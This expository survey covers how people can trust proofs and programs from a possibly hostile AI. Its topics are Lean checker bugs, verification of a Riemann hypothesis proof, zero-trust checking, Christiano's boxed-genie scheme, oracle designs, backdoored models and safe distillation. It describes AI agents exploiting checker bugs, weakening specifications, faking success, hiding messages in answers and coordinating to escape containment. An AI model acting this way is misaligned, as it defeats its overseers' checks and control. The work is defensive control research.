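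A second checker helps more when its errors are unrelated to the first's. If each wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand, both will then accept only about one in a million. Shared code raises that rate. Another Lean checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because it reused that part of the design. A deliberate search raises the rate further, because an AI looking for a bad proof that both checkers will accept needs to find only one. Kumar believed that the two bugs had coincided by chance, but could not rule out that the model had seen a report of the bug in nanoda. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) calls the danger theoretical so far, having seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to.

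Joachim Breitner responded with con-leche, a checker that has its own proof of correctness. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof establishes that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. This means that all the accepted statements are true together in some interpretation, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction. The proof assumes that set theory itself is consistent.

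The official Lean kernel checked this proof, so trust in con-leche depends partly on the kernel whose bugs prompted the project. This would be a problem only if Claude's proof relied on another undiscovered kernel bug. The proof covers con-leche's own code, but not the compiler and runtime software that turn that code into a working program. To reduce the risk from bugs in that software, Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into Rust and used a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both languages.

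Most other Lean checkers have no such proof, but developers can test them. The Lean Kernel Arena runs checkers on a collection of valid and invalid proofs and ranks them primarily by how many invalid proofs they accept. In December 2026 it listed 36 checkers.

### Seventeen million lines of Lean

The largest test of these methods came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function ζ, which are closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof had about 17 million lines in 175,187 Lean files. Alpöge released it without a paper, explaining that a sufficiently detailed one would be huge and unreadable. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more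 than 250,000 pages.

Eight days earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, had listed four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code. Does it compile? Is the theorem it proves really the one in the formal statement? Does that statement mean the same as the informal version? And does the proof rely on a kernel bug? The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and certified the proof as correct.

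The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where specialists in Lean and number theory had examined it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year before the proof appeared, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could adapt its wording to suit the proof. In ordinary notation it reads:

For every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1, and *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, then the real part of *s* is ½.

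In Lean the natural numbers start at 0, so −2(*n* + 1) runs through −2, −4, −6, …, which are the zeros that the hypothesis excludes. The condition *s* ≠ 1 is needed because ζ is infinite at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof. The communities then had to confirm that the theorem in Alpöge's library was Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean code can redefine notation so that a line that looks like the hypothesis means something else. They wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib, and two independent programs compared this statement with the library's theorem. Rute (2025) had asked for such a comparison tool on the Lean community's chat forum, and wanted people to treat any failure in it as seriously as a kernel bug.

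Several checkers then accepted the exported proof, among them the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and others written in different programming languages. The export is inert data, whereas Lean source files can contain code that runs during compilation, and malicious code might have interfered with the checkers.

People outside Anthropic published their own checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the library proves five main theorems, including the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. All five depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had tampered with the definition of ζ. Nanoda checked the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. The copies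 of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. This was a failure of completeness, and a newer version of con-leche fixed it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo with the same result.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the proof that is about 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein confirmed that it proves the same five statements and that six checkers accept it. The short version gives some protection against checker bugs, because a bug triggered by the long proof might not affect a proof written differently. It gives no extra protection against errors in the statements, which are identical in both versions.

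### What a reader of the proof must still trust

To learn what Alpöge's library claims, a reader needs only two of its files and Mathlib's definitions of ζ and the complex numbers. The map of the files in pengowray's *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* shows that those two contain all the statements and the other 175,185 files are proof. The table lists what the reader still relies on after all the checks.

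| Possible error | What people did about it | What the reader still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| A step in the proof is invalid | Ran several checkers, two of them verified | Set theory, and at least one checker with its compiler and machine |
| The library proves a different theorem | Compared it with a file that imports only Mathlib | The exporting and comparing programs |
| The formal statement is not the Riemann hypothesis | Had specialists examine Mathlib's definitions | Those specialists, or the reader's own understanding |
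| The checks did not run as reported | Repeated them in many places and published the files | The people who reported them, unless the reader repeats a check |

The checks were less independent of Claude than the number of people involved suggests. Claude helped find the proof and wrote con-leche. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets Claude operate a computer. Anyone who thinks that Claude might be hostile should therefore run one or more checkers without its help, preferably including one that it did not write, such as nanoda. This takes little effort, because Sutherland published the exported proof and the commands, and con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory.

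Buzzard found it harder to check another of Anthropic's results, a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory, and the proof compiled only on a larger machine lent by Anthropic. Borrowing a machine is reasonable between people who trust one another, but it adds the lender's machine to the trusted base. A hostile lender could make the machine report success whatever the files contained.

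None of these checks explains why the theorem is true. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with AI systems from three companies, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. The Lean proof covers the whole argument, but the guide reduced it to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms and had not yet proved any of them outright.

### Zero-trust checking of software

The programs that verify software usually depend on more unchecked code than Lean does. Verus, which verifies Rust programs, turns a program and its specification into queries for a solver called z3. It accepts the program if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query, meaning that nothing can violate the specification. People have found dozens of soundness bugs in z3. An AI agent whose reward depends on passing Verus has a reason to look for another bug, or for an easier way to get its programs accepted. *Zero-Trust Formal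 Methods* (Philipp, 2026) cites a model that learned to do this by inserting a false assumption, from which anything can be proved.

Philipp built a system that does not take the word of any AI agent or solver. The agents, mostly copies of Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the proofs and code, including about 87,000 lines of Rust for the fast checkers. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs. The work on each kind of certificate goes through these stages:

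1. Agents write a specification in Isabelle, together with a simple checker and a proof that the checker is sound.
2. After a review, the system *freezes* the specification, so that the agents who work from it cannot change it.
3. Other agents write a faster checker in Rust and verify it with Verus.
4. A solver's answer counts only if a verified checker accepts the certificate, which uses hints like those in the refutation of the four clauses on *x* and *y*.

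Each finished program comes with a *trust manifest*, a list of everything its users must still trust. It includes Isabelle's kernel, the compilers, parts of Verus, the specifications, and the programs that read input and print verdicts.

The threat model assumes that any agent may be wrong or may cheat, for example by weakening a specification, editing a test or reporting a success that did not happen. Philipp does not assume that agents have a particular malicious aim, but wants the design to withstand an agent that acts like an adversary rewarded for a passing verdict. The threat model excludes attacks on the hardware or the operating system.

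The system certified all 3,726 queries that Verus sent to z3 for 20 Rust packages. This took about 22 minutes on a laptop, roughly as long as Verus itself took. But the packages were the three fast checkers and 17 examples from Philipp's own project, so the result does not show how well the system would work on other people's code.

A second set of certificates came from answer-set programming, a technique that can search for attacks on a security protocol or for the cheapest set of defences. In 15,662 of 15,693 runs, both checkers, one from Isabelle and one in Rust, accepted the proof. The other 31 runs produced no valid proof, and the system drew no conclusion from them.

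This design appears circular, because Verus relies on z3 to verify the fast checkers, which then certify z3's answers. Philipp avoids this circularity by requiring that a checker that does not depend on Verus also accept every certificate.

Comparing these checkers with existing tools exposed soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers. For example, z3 reported that no set meets certain simple conditions, although {0, 1, 2, 3} does.

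Two of the defects let a check succeed on the wrong question. The proof checker drat-trim treats a number with a leading zero as base 8, so it reads 010 as 8. If a problem requires variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, and the file writes 10 as 010, drat-trim applies both requirements to variable 8 and accepts a proof of contradiction, although the original problem is easy to satisfy. The solver Sundance ignored commands that withdraw an assumption, so it proved a contradiction in a problem that still contained the withdrawn assumption. Philipp's verified checker correctly accepted that proof, because it was valid for the problem the checker received. A checker therefore has to read the user's original question for itself, as the checkers in LEDA do.

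Philipp also planted defects in the system to test its safeguards. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate. The ordinary programs that enforce the process, for instance by protecting frozen specifications or detecting empty tests, missed some of the defects. Philipp repaired these programs and repeated the test successfully, but notes that such a test covers only attacks somebody has thought of.

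### Proofs of a weaker statement

The checks described so far do not show that the formal statement is the one people care about. The Xena post gives a two-line Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because *a*, *b* and *c* can all be 0.

That mistake makes the statement too strong, and someone would notice it when no proof could be found. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous, because it makes the proof easier. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict one another, and any conclusion follows from them. For example, a sound kernel will accept a proof of any theorem that begins "let *n* be a whole number greater than 5 and less than 3". Rute (2025) lists inconsistent assumptions before a theorem as one way an AI-written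 proof can look believable when it isn't, though such cases had been rare.

Buzzard found many weaker statements in the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems, but in about 38 cases it did not state the paper's main result. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, so the danger was that readers would assume Lean had checked any paper that came with Lean code.

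Statements with long definitions are harder to judge. The classification of finite simple groups says that every finite simple group, a basic building block of symmetry, belongs to a known list. An AI system from the company Axiom has proved it in Lean, but the definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it. The proof does rule out a definition that wrongly leaves a group off the list, because the statement would then be false and no proof would exist. But it wouldn't reveal a definition that was too broad, because the list would then cover too much and the theorem would be easier to prove.

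Software specifications can be too weak in the same way. In an example from de Moura, an AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. This guarantee is useful, but two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it, without compressing anything. The AI's version also passed zlib's test suite, which gives evidence about behavior the theorem doesn't cover.

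A correct formal statement still doesn't show that an accompanying paper is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its proof in ordinary language. An AI that translates a written proof succeeds when Lean accepts some proof of the theorem, so it may repair or replace a faulty argument. The objection does not affect the formal theorem, which does not depend on the written argument. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) counts the result among formalised theorems.

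Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program stops. No method can therefore resolve them in every text, but a specialist can still examine a single statement, which is usually much shorter than its proof.

### Reviews, frozen specifications and second formalisations

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was the best protected against error, because other people had written and published it before the proof existed. This protection works for famous problems in well-developed fields. But a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks, and a newly invented theory would have no earlier definitions to rely on.

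Proving familiar facts from a definition is a good way to test it. Loeffler and Stoll used the same body of definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, and the proof would probably have failed if the definitions had been badly wrong. A mistake could still go unnoticed in a case that the familiar facts do not cover.

Freezing a specification stops an AI from weakening it to make its own task easier, but it also preserves any mistake already in it. So the review before the freeze matters most. One of Philipp's specifications, a description of an intermediate language inside Verus, went through six reviews, and four of them found serious errors, though the system's own tests had all passed each time. The reviewers were useful because they produced counterexamples, which Philipp kept as permanent tests. But nearly all of Philipp's agents, including the reviewers,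 were copies of the same model, and Philipp warns that they may make the same mistakes.

Comparing several formalisations of the same idea can expose a mistake in one of them. Ideally, two groups formalise a statement independently, and a proof assistant then proves that the two versions are equivalent. Philipp's project used a weaker form of this check. It compared its definition of answer sets with the behaviour of an existing solver on 958 small programs, and the two agreed on all of them. Such agreement cannot reveal a mistake common to both, and it is less reassuring here because the solver had errors of its own. Published standards are also imperfect references. Philipp found that a literal reading of one rule in the standard language for solvers disagreed with the solver z3 on 12,867 inputs, and had to implement what the rule evidently meant instead.

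AI can also help compare formal statements with informal ones. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that score how well the two match, which may save reviewers time. But a high score does not establish that the two mean the same thing, and a user who relies on it is believing one AI about the work of another.

Even a specification without mistakes may omit something the user needs. Philipp's specification for one checker requires only that it never accept a false claim. A program that secretly rejected certain valid certificates, or copied its input somewhere else, would still satisfy that requirement. The proof would not reveal either problem, so a reviewer has to think of what else the program should not do and forbid it in the specification.

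## Correct answers chosen by a hostile source

A sound checker rejects every wrong answer, but it may accept many right ones, and the source decides which of these the user receives. Suppose a company asks an AI for a delivery schedule that meets every deadline and stays within a budget, and 1,024 schedules qualify. Picking one takes ten yes-or-no decisions, or ten bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A hostile AI can use those ten bits for its own ends, for example by picking a schedule that leaves one warehouse empty every Tuesday night. The checker will accept that schedule because it meets the company's requirements. The NSA's choice of seeds for its elliptic curves raised the same worry.

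The user can forbid an empty warehouse only if they think of that possibility. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes possible futures that meet every criterion people have thought to check but are still terrible. A hostile AI could design such a future, but a wide enough search would also find one without a hostile designer.

The source's choice among correct answers does little harm if the user only wants to know whether a theorem is true, because a program can check the proof and report the verdict without anyone reading the proof. The choice matters when someone reads the answer, runs it or builds it. A source can also choose among valid certificates. For the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, the coefficients 15 and −19 work as well as 4 and −5, so a source could hide a message in the pair it sends. The user can keep such a message from getting through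 by having a program check the certificate and then delete it.

### Christiano's genie

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Paul Christiano (2010) asked how useful a source could be if it always picks the most harmful correct answer. Christiano imagined a genie that is more intelligent than all human scientists and engineers combined and wants to destroy human civilisation. The genie is in a bottle and can communicate only through a filter that the bottle's owner programs. The owner can either destroy the genie or release it into another world, from which it cannot affect ours. The genie wants release more than anything else, and the owner can summon new genies at will.

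The owner wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but even a valid proof could contain an encoded threat or persuasion. Christiano therefore has the filter read the proof and send the owner only a single bit indicating whether it is valid. The filter accepts messages for ten minutes and always reports at exactly ten minutes, so the genie cannot use the timing of the report to send a signal.

With enough of these one-bit reports, the owner can reconstruct a whole proof. Take a small case in which the genies can find three valid answers, 1001, 1101 and 101100, and would like the owner to receive 1101 because it does some harm. The owner puts each question to a new genie:

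| Can you find a valid answer … | Filter's report |
|---|---|
| of length 1? Of length 2? Of length 3? | no, no, no |
| of length 4? | yes |
| of length 4 that begins with 0? | no, so it begins with 1 |
| of length 4 that begins with 10? | yes |
| of length 4 that begins with 100? | yes |
| of length 4 that begins with 1000? | no, so the answer is 1001 |

The owner releases a genie after a "yes" and destroys it after a "no". No genie can obtain a false "yes", because the filter requires a valid answer, so a genie can lie only by withholding one. To steer the owner to 1101, the genie asked for an answer beginning with 10 would have to withhold 1001, and the owner would then destroy it. Genies that have no valid answer are destroyed too, but nothing they do can change the report.

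The owner gets the shortest answer the genies can find, with ties broken by alphabetical order. If every genie answers honestly, none of them influences which answer this is. The answer may not be the shortest that exists. A commenter suggested demanding a proof that no shorter one exists, but Christiano expected that even a very intelligent genie could not supply one.

This method takes two questions per bit, one to find the length and one to find the bit, so a proof of a trillion bits would take two trillion questions. Christiano sketched a way to do it with about 80. The owner first finds the right length in about 40 questions by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths, since 2⁴⁰ is roughly a trillion. The owner then adds random constraints, such as "an even number of these randomly chosen bits are 1". Half of all possible strings satisfy each constraint, so if 1,024 proofs have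 the right length, ten constraints leave about one. Finding how many constraints to add takes another 40 questions. The filter can then release a whole message, because only one message that the genie knows of will pass. The owner gets a random proof rather than the alphabetically first one.

Even if everything works, the method protects the owner only against the genie deliberately choosing a harmful answer. Christiano notes that if almost all cures for cancer would also wipe out humanity, a cure that nobody chose would probably do so too.

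### Why the scheme fails

The scheme needs a filter without bugs, a bottle that really is closed, and an owner who keeps every promise. Each genie must also care more about its own release than about anything the genies could achieve together. Christiano thought a real AI could meet this condition if its only goal was to have someone press a reward button before a punishment button. He thought this goal would be much easier to build in than good values.

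Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected in the comments that the genies could cooperate without communicating, since each can work out that the others are in the same position. They could all withhold every proof except the shortest one that contains a harmful message. Christiano and a commenter called jimrandomh replied that cooperation gives a genie no reason to accept its own destruction. Another commenter, nshepperd, suggested that an escaped genie could pursue a compromise between all the genies' goals, and that each genie might value its share of the compromise more than its own release. Christiano agreed that the scheme would then be insecure.

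About two years later Wei Dai, who works on decision theory, raised a harder version of the objection, based on the puzzle in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. One AI wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. A powerful being gives one of them control of the universe, depending on a digit of π:

- If the digit is even, the staples AI gets a universe that can produce 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples.
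- If the digit is odd, the paperclip AI gets a universe that can produce 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples.

Before either AI has calculated the digit, both would gain from a promise to hand over control, because each would exchange a 50% chance of getting 10¹⁰ of the things it wants for a 50% chance of getting 10²⁰. The digit turns out to be odd, so the paperclip AI would lose everything by keeping the promise. It will still keep the promise if it acts the way it would have wanted to commit itself to act beforehand.

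The genies are in a similar position before the questions begin. None of them knows whether it will have a proof and go free or have none and be destroyed. If an escaped genie could do enough for the others, all of them might gain on average by committing to withhold proofs whenever this helps one of them escape. A genie that later had a proof might then keep the commitment and accept destruction. Christiano's post had already suggested that an escaped AI could offer to press the others' reward buttons many times.

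A commenter called cousin_it pointed out that an AI that takes seriously many hypotheses about the world outside its box may act for reasons its owner would never consider. Christiano later gave the example of an AI that wants its reward button pressed. It might refuse the reward because it suspects that it is a simulation, and that someone will press the real button only if the simulated AI refuses.

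Christiano came to accept these objections. In a note added to the post, he conceded that the argument needs a theorem of the form "a rational agent will do X", and that nobody knew how to prove one. In a second note, he wrote that the scheme "doesn't work at all" and referred readers to Wei Dai and cousin_it. Genies that cooperate still cannot get an invalid proof past the filter, but they can make any valid proof they like appear to be the shortest, so the owner again receives the answer that a hostile source prefers.

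One remedy, suggested by the commenter jsteinhardt, is to ask only questions with a single right answer. The genies could still refuse to answer, but they could not choose among correct answers. Many useful questions, however, have more than one. The owner could also impose random constraints without asking the genies how many to use. Each constraint would remove about half of the valid answers, but the owner would not know when only one was left.

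### Short lists and unread answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), where an "oracle" is an AI that can only answer questions, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke proposed two other designs. They assume that the AI maximises a reward, that at least one possible output would lead to its escape, and that escape would bring it the highest reward.

Their *low-bandwidth* design lets the AI choose only from a list of answers that the user believes could not lead to an escape. The list might contain "yes" and "no", the names of some companies, or every message shorter than the shortest one that could plausibly do harm. Suppose the user lists five companies and asks which one's shares will do best next week. The reward is (5 − *r*)/4, where *r* is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week, so the AI earns 1 for choosing the best company and 0 for choosing the worst.

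The AI still chooses from the list, so the design is only as safe as the least safe item on it. Lists that are each safe may also be unsafe in combination. If the user trusts messages of up to five bits and needs a ten-bit answer, two AIs could each supply half of a harmful ten-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the user to confirm and reward the first half before asking for the second. The AI must also pursue only the reward for its current answer, or it could spread a harmful message over many questions.

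Giving an answer can also make it true. If investors buy shares in whichever company the AI names, the AI can name any company and be right. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*, meaning the best answer is the same whether or not the AI gives it.

Their *counterfactual* design does not limit the length of the answer. It removes the AI's reason to influence the reader:

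1. The AI gives its answer *o* to a question about some measurable quantity *F*, such as a company's profit.
2. With a small probability, an *erasure* takes place. Nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits until *F* is known and rewards the AI for accuracy.
3. Otherwise the AI receives a reward of zero and is off before anyone reads the answer.

The AI is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads, so it gains no reward by manipulating a reader. With a reward such as −(*F* − *o*)², a reward-maximising AI has only one best answer, which is the value of *F* that it expects if nobody reads the answer.

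Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies, rewarding it only for accuracy on predictions that nobody read. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 with its prediction unread, the network learns to predict 6, and once people read this the profit becomes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on read ones. A network rewarded for accuracy on read predictions would do best by predicting 10.5, because 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, and this would raise the profit it was supposed to predict.

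The counterfactual design works only for questions that an automatic system can settle later. To ask whether a medical treatment works, the user must be prepared to test the treatment whenever the AI's answer is erased. The user also must not ask a second AI a question whose answer was erased, because the first AI might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

The designs depend on the AI's motives to different degrees. The counterfactual design offers no protection against an AI that has some aim besides its reward, since people will read a message of any length from the AI. A short list still confines such an AI to answers the user has inspected, though the AI may pick a bad one. Users cannot easily tell which kind of AI they have. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motives that could all do well in training: reward-seeking and its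 close relatives, scheming for long-term influence, and mixtures of more distant motives.

### When the answer is a program

A hostile source has far more choice when it supplies a program than when it supplies a single answer, because it decides what the program does with every input. Testing the program on random inputs measures its *average-case* correctness, the share of inputs on which it is right, but doesn't establish *worst-case* correctness, which means being right on every input. If inputs are 100 bits long and the program is wrong on only one of them, even a trillion random tests have less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of finding that input.

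In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) imagine a tax authority that buys a model to screen tax returns for fraud. The model classifies 90% of returns correctly, but its maker has hidden a *backdoor* in it that lets a fraudulent return pass if the filer writes the address a certain way, such as "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". The maker can sell this service to tax evaders. Goldwasser and others had already shown that some backdoors cannot be detected without breaking standard cryptography.

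Goldwasser and colleagues show that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 101 but is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add 40 and 75, the user picks a random number, say 30, and asks the program for 40 + 30, for 75 − 30, and for the sum of the two results. The correct answers are 70, 45 and 14, and 14 is 40 + 75 modulo 101. Each of the three calls goes wrong about 15% of the time, so the final result is right more than half the time, and a majority vote over many random numbers is almost certainly right.

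This simple version fails against a source that answers every sum containing 40 wrongly. Goldwasser and colleagues prove stronger versions in which the attacker chooses the input, but they have to assume that the right answers follow a simple pattern, such as lying close to a linear function. They also guarantee only that the answer is accurate on average, not exactly correct, and that it is essentially the same whether or not the program had a backdoor.

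### The safe distillation game

*Safe distillation with a powerful untrusted AI* asks whether the AI that supplied a program can help the user guard against it. *Distillation* means training or building one system to imitate another. The system to be imitated, *g*, might be a person whose judgement is reliable but slow. It answers yes or no to questions that are *n* bits long, and the user knows that some description of *n*² bits captures its behaviour. The game has four stages:

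1. Nature picks *g* and, at random, one input *x*\* on which a wrong answer would be catastrophic. The user knows neither the description of *g* nor *x*\*.
2. The AI hands over a program *f* that is supposed to behave like *g*.
3. For a limited time, the user can put questions to *g*, read the code of *f* and question the AI.
4. The user puts *f* to work and can no longer consult *g*. For each input, the user either accepts the answer of *f* or flags it as doubtful, and may ask the AI for help.

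The user must flag *x*\* if *f* gets it wrong. If *f* is perfect and the AI has been honest throughout, the user may flag at most 1% of inputs, since flagging everything would be safe but useless. The theorem is that, when *n* is large enough, a user with ordinary computing power can win this game with probability above 98%.

The user first asks *g* *n*³ random questions. Let *B* be the set of all programs with *n*²-bit descriptions that give the same answers as *g* to these questions. The AI reports how many programs *B* contains and supports the count with an interactive proof. When a new input arrives, the user asks the AI to prove that more than 99% of the programs in *B* agree with *f* on it. The user flags the input if the AI cannot prove this or has ever broken the rules of a proof.

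The method works because almost every program in *B* is right about almost every input. When *n* = 10,000, a program that differs from *g* on at least one in 10,000 inputs would have to pass a trillion random tests, which has a probability of about e^(−100,000,000). There are 2^100,000,000 possible programs, far fewer than e^100,000,000, so most likely no such program survives. Then, on at least 99% of inputs, at least 99% of the programs in *B* agree with *g*.

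*x*\* is random, so it is very probably one of those inputs. If *f* is wrong on *x*\*, at most 1% of the programs in *B* agree with *f* there, so the AI cannot prove that more than 99% do, and the user flags *x*\*. If *f* is perfect, an honest AI can supply the proof for at least 99% of inputs.

The user can distinguish a set containing 99% of *B* from one containing 1% by applying random constraints, much as Christiano did. The user picks enough constraints that the larger set would probably still have a member satisfying all of them, while the smaller set probably would not. The AI then has to produce such a member, which the user tests against the stored answers.

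An earlier game, in Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, had a much less hopeful result. An attacker alters a function so that it fails on a random input, and a defender must tell this input from an ordinary one. With unlimited computing power, the defender can succeed if the altered function differs from the original on few enough inputs. With realistic computing power and under standard cryptographic assumptions, the defender cannot succeed for small programs in general, because the attacker can scramble the code. In the safe distillation game, the user also gets direct answers from *g* and help from the AI, which the defender lacks.

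### What the theorem's assumptions cost

A hostile source would choose the bad input deliberately. Suppose *g* follows a simple rule with one exception, such as refusing any request that contains a certain rare phrase. None of the random questions contains the phrase, so most programs in *B* may ignore the exception. If *f* ignores it too, the AI can prove that nearly all of *B* agrees with *f*, and the user accepts a wrong answer. *Safe distillation with a powerful untrusted AI* lists this as a limitation to overcome. Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose the input, but they have to rule out isolated exceptions of this kind.

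Christiano and colleagues see the same gap in their own game, which they meant as a model of an AI that cooperates during training and stops later. The inputs that trigger such a change would depend on the AI's design and training and would not be drawn at random. Moreover, "random" in the safe distillation game means that every string of *n* bits is equally likely, and almost all such strings would be gibberish to a language model.

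The user also needs the untrusted AI every time *f* answers a question, although the AI only has to reply once to each input if the user sends the random choices for the proofs in advance. The AI regains some freedom of choice, because it can refuse to give a proof for any answer, and the user will then flag that answer even if it is correct. A hostile AI could refuse proofs for the questions that matter most. Even with an honest AI, a service that handles a million questions a day might have to deal with 10,000 flagged answers.

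The proof also assumes an AI with unlimited computing power. To count the programs in *B*, the AI goes through every possible description. There are about 10³⁰¹⁰ of these even for *n* = 100, so no AI will ever do this. The theorem shows that the answers from *g* contain enough information to expose a bad *f*, but it does not give a method that anyone could run.

Collecting enough answers would also be difficult. By the same argument, a program with a description of *d* bits needs about 7,000 · *d* of them. For a language model of a trillion bits, that is 7 × 10¹⁵ answers, far too many to collect if *g* is a person. Fewer might be enough in practice, but this proof would no longer guarantee the result.

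Developers can already try a cruder form of distillation, training a fresh model on the outputs of a powerful one they distrust in the hope that the new model picks up the old one's abilities but not any bad aims. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* calls such techniques "mildly to moderately promising". Distilling abilities learned through reinforcement learning takes far less compute than the original training, but it is hard to judge how well the method removes bad aims.

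## Recomputing in a trusted setting

If an AI is more capable than its user, it is not obvious how the user could redo its work. The answer is that the work usually has two parts. *Discovery* means finding a method or an argument, and it may take abilities that the user lacks. *Execution* means carrying out a method that someone has already written down. Very few people could have invented Euclid's algorithm, but a schoolchild can follow it, and a cheap computer can run it on numbers thousands of digits long. A user can leave the discovery to an AI and keep the execution in the trusted setting, in any of four ways:

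- *Redo every step* of a calculation by rules the user already trusts.
- *Prove an algorithm correct once*, whoever wrote it, and then run it locally.
- *Treat the AI's output as a hint* for a method that would reach the right answer without it.
- *Have people reconstruct the result* in terms they understand.

None of these works when the execution needs the AI's abilities. If asking the model is the only known way to get an answer, the user can only run it again or ask a different model.

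### Redoing every step

The proof assistant HOL Light redoes calculations in full. Beeson gives the example of a command that appears to confirm (*x* + *y*)² = *x*² + 2*xy* + *y*² in one step. HOL Light actually goes through many small steps, such as expanding (*x* + *y*)(*x* + *y*) into *x*(*x* + *y*) + *y*(*x* + *y*), and justifies each one by its basic rules. Nobody has proved that the command works correctly, or even stated exactly what it should produce. Neither is necessary, because a bug in the command could make it fail or prove something the user did not want, but could not make it prove something false.

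Recomputing requires the trusted setting to already contain a routine method for the calculation. HOL Light can multiply polynomials, but to factorise *t*¹¹⁹ − 1, a user would find the factors in another program, such as the algebra system Sage, and then confirm them in HOL Light. This is checking rather than recomputing, because the factors come from the other program. Redoing every step is also slow. Beeson counts the inefficiency of calculating by logic among the main obstacles to combining computation with proof.

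### Proving an algorithm once and running it

A proof assistant can skip most of the steps in a proof if someone first proves that a faster method always works. Suppose "even" describes any number reached from 0 by repeatedly adding 2. A step-by-step proof that 7,316,482 is even then takes 3,658,241 additions. The user can instead write a small program that checks only the last digit, prove once that every number it accepts is even, and run it. Writing an algorithm, proving it correct and running it in the same system is what logicians call *reflection*.

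Georges Gonthier used reflection in a formal proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. The proof shows that if some map needed five colours, the smallest such map would have to contain at least one arrangement of countries from a finite list. It then shows that each arrangement is *reducible*, meaning that no smallest counterexample can contain it.

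Gonthier wrote a program that tests arrangements and proved in Coq that it approves only reducible ones. The proof for any particular arrangement then has two steps:

1. Apply the general theorem: if the program approves this arrangement, the arrangement is reducible.
2. Run the program and see that it approves the arrangement.

A longhand proof for one arrangement that Beeson quotes would have to cover more than 20 million cases. The two-step proof lists none of them, but Coq took an hour to check it because it had to run the program. Reflection therefore shortens the proof much more than it shortens the computation.

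Barendregt calls the justification for leaving the calculation out of the proof the *Poincaré principle*. Under this principle, a proof of a statement about 4 also counts as a proof of the same statement about 2 + 2, if an algorithm that has been proved correct shows that the two are equal.

Reflection can settle doubts about large computations. The referees of Thomas Hales's original proof of the Kepler conjecture recommended publishing it but would not certify its computations. The 2014 formal proof used reflection and removed that doubt. For part of it, Isabelle translated formulas into an ordinary programming language, ran the resulting program, and accepted the formulas as theorems if the run succeeded.

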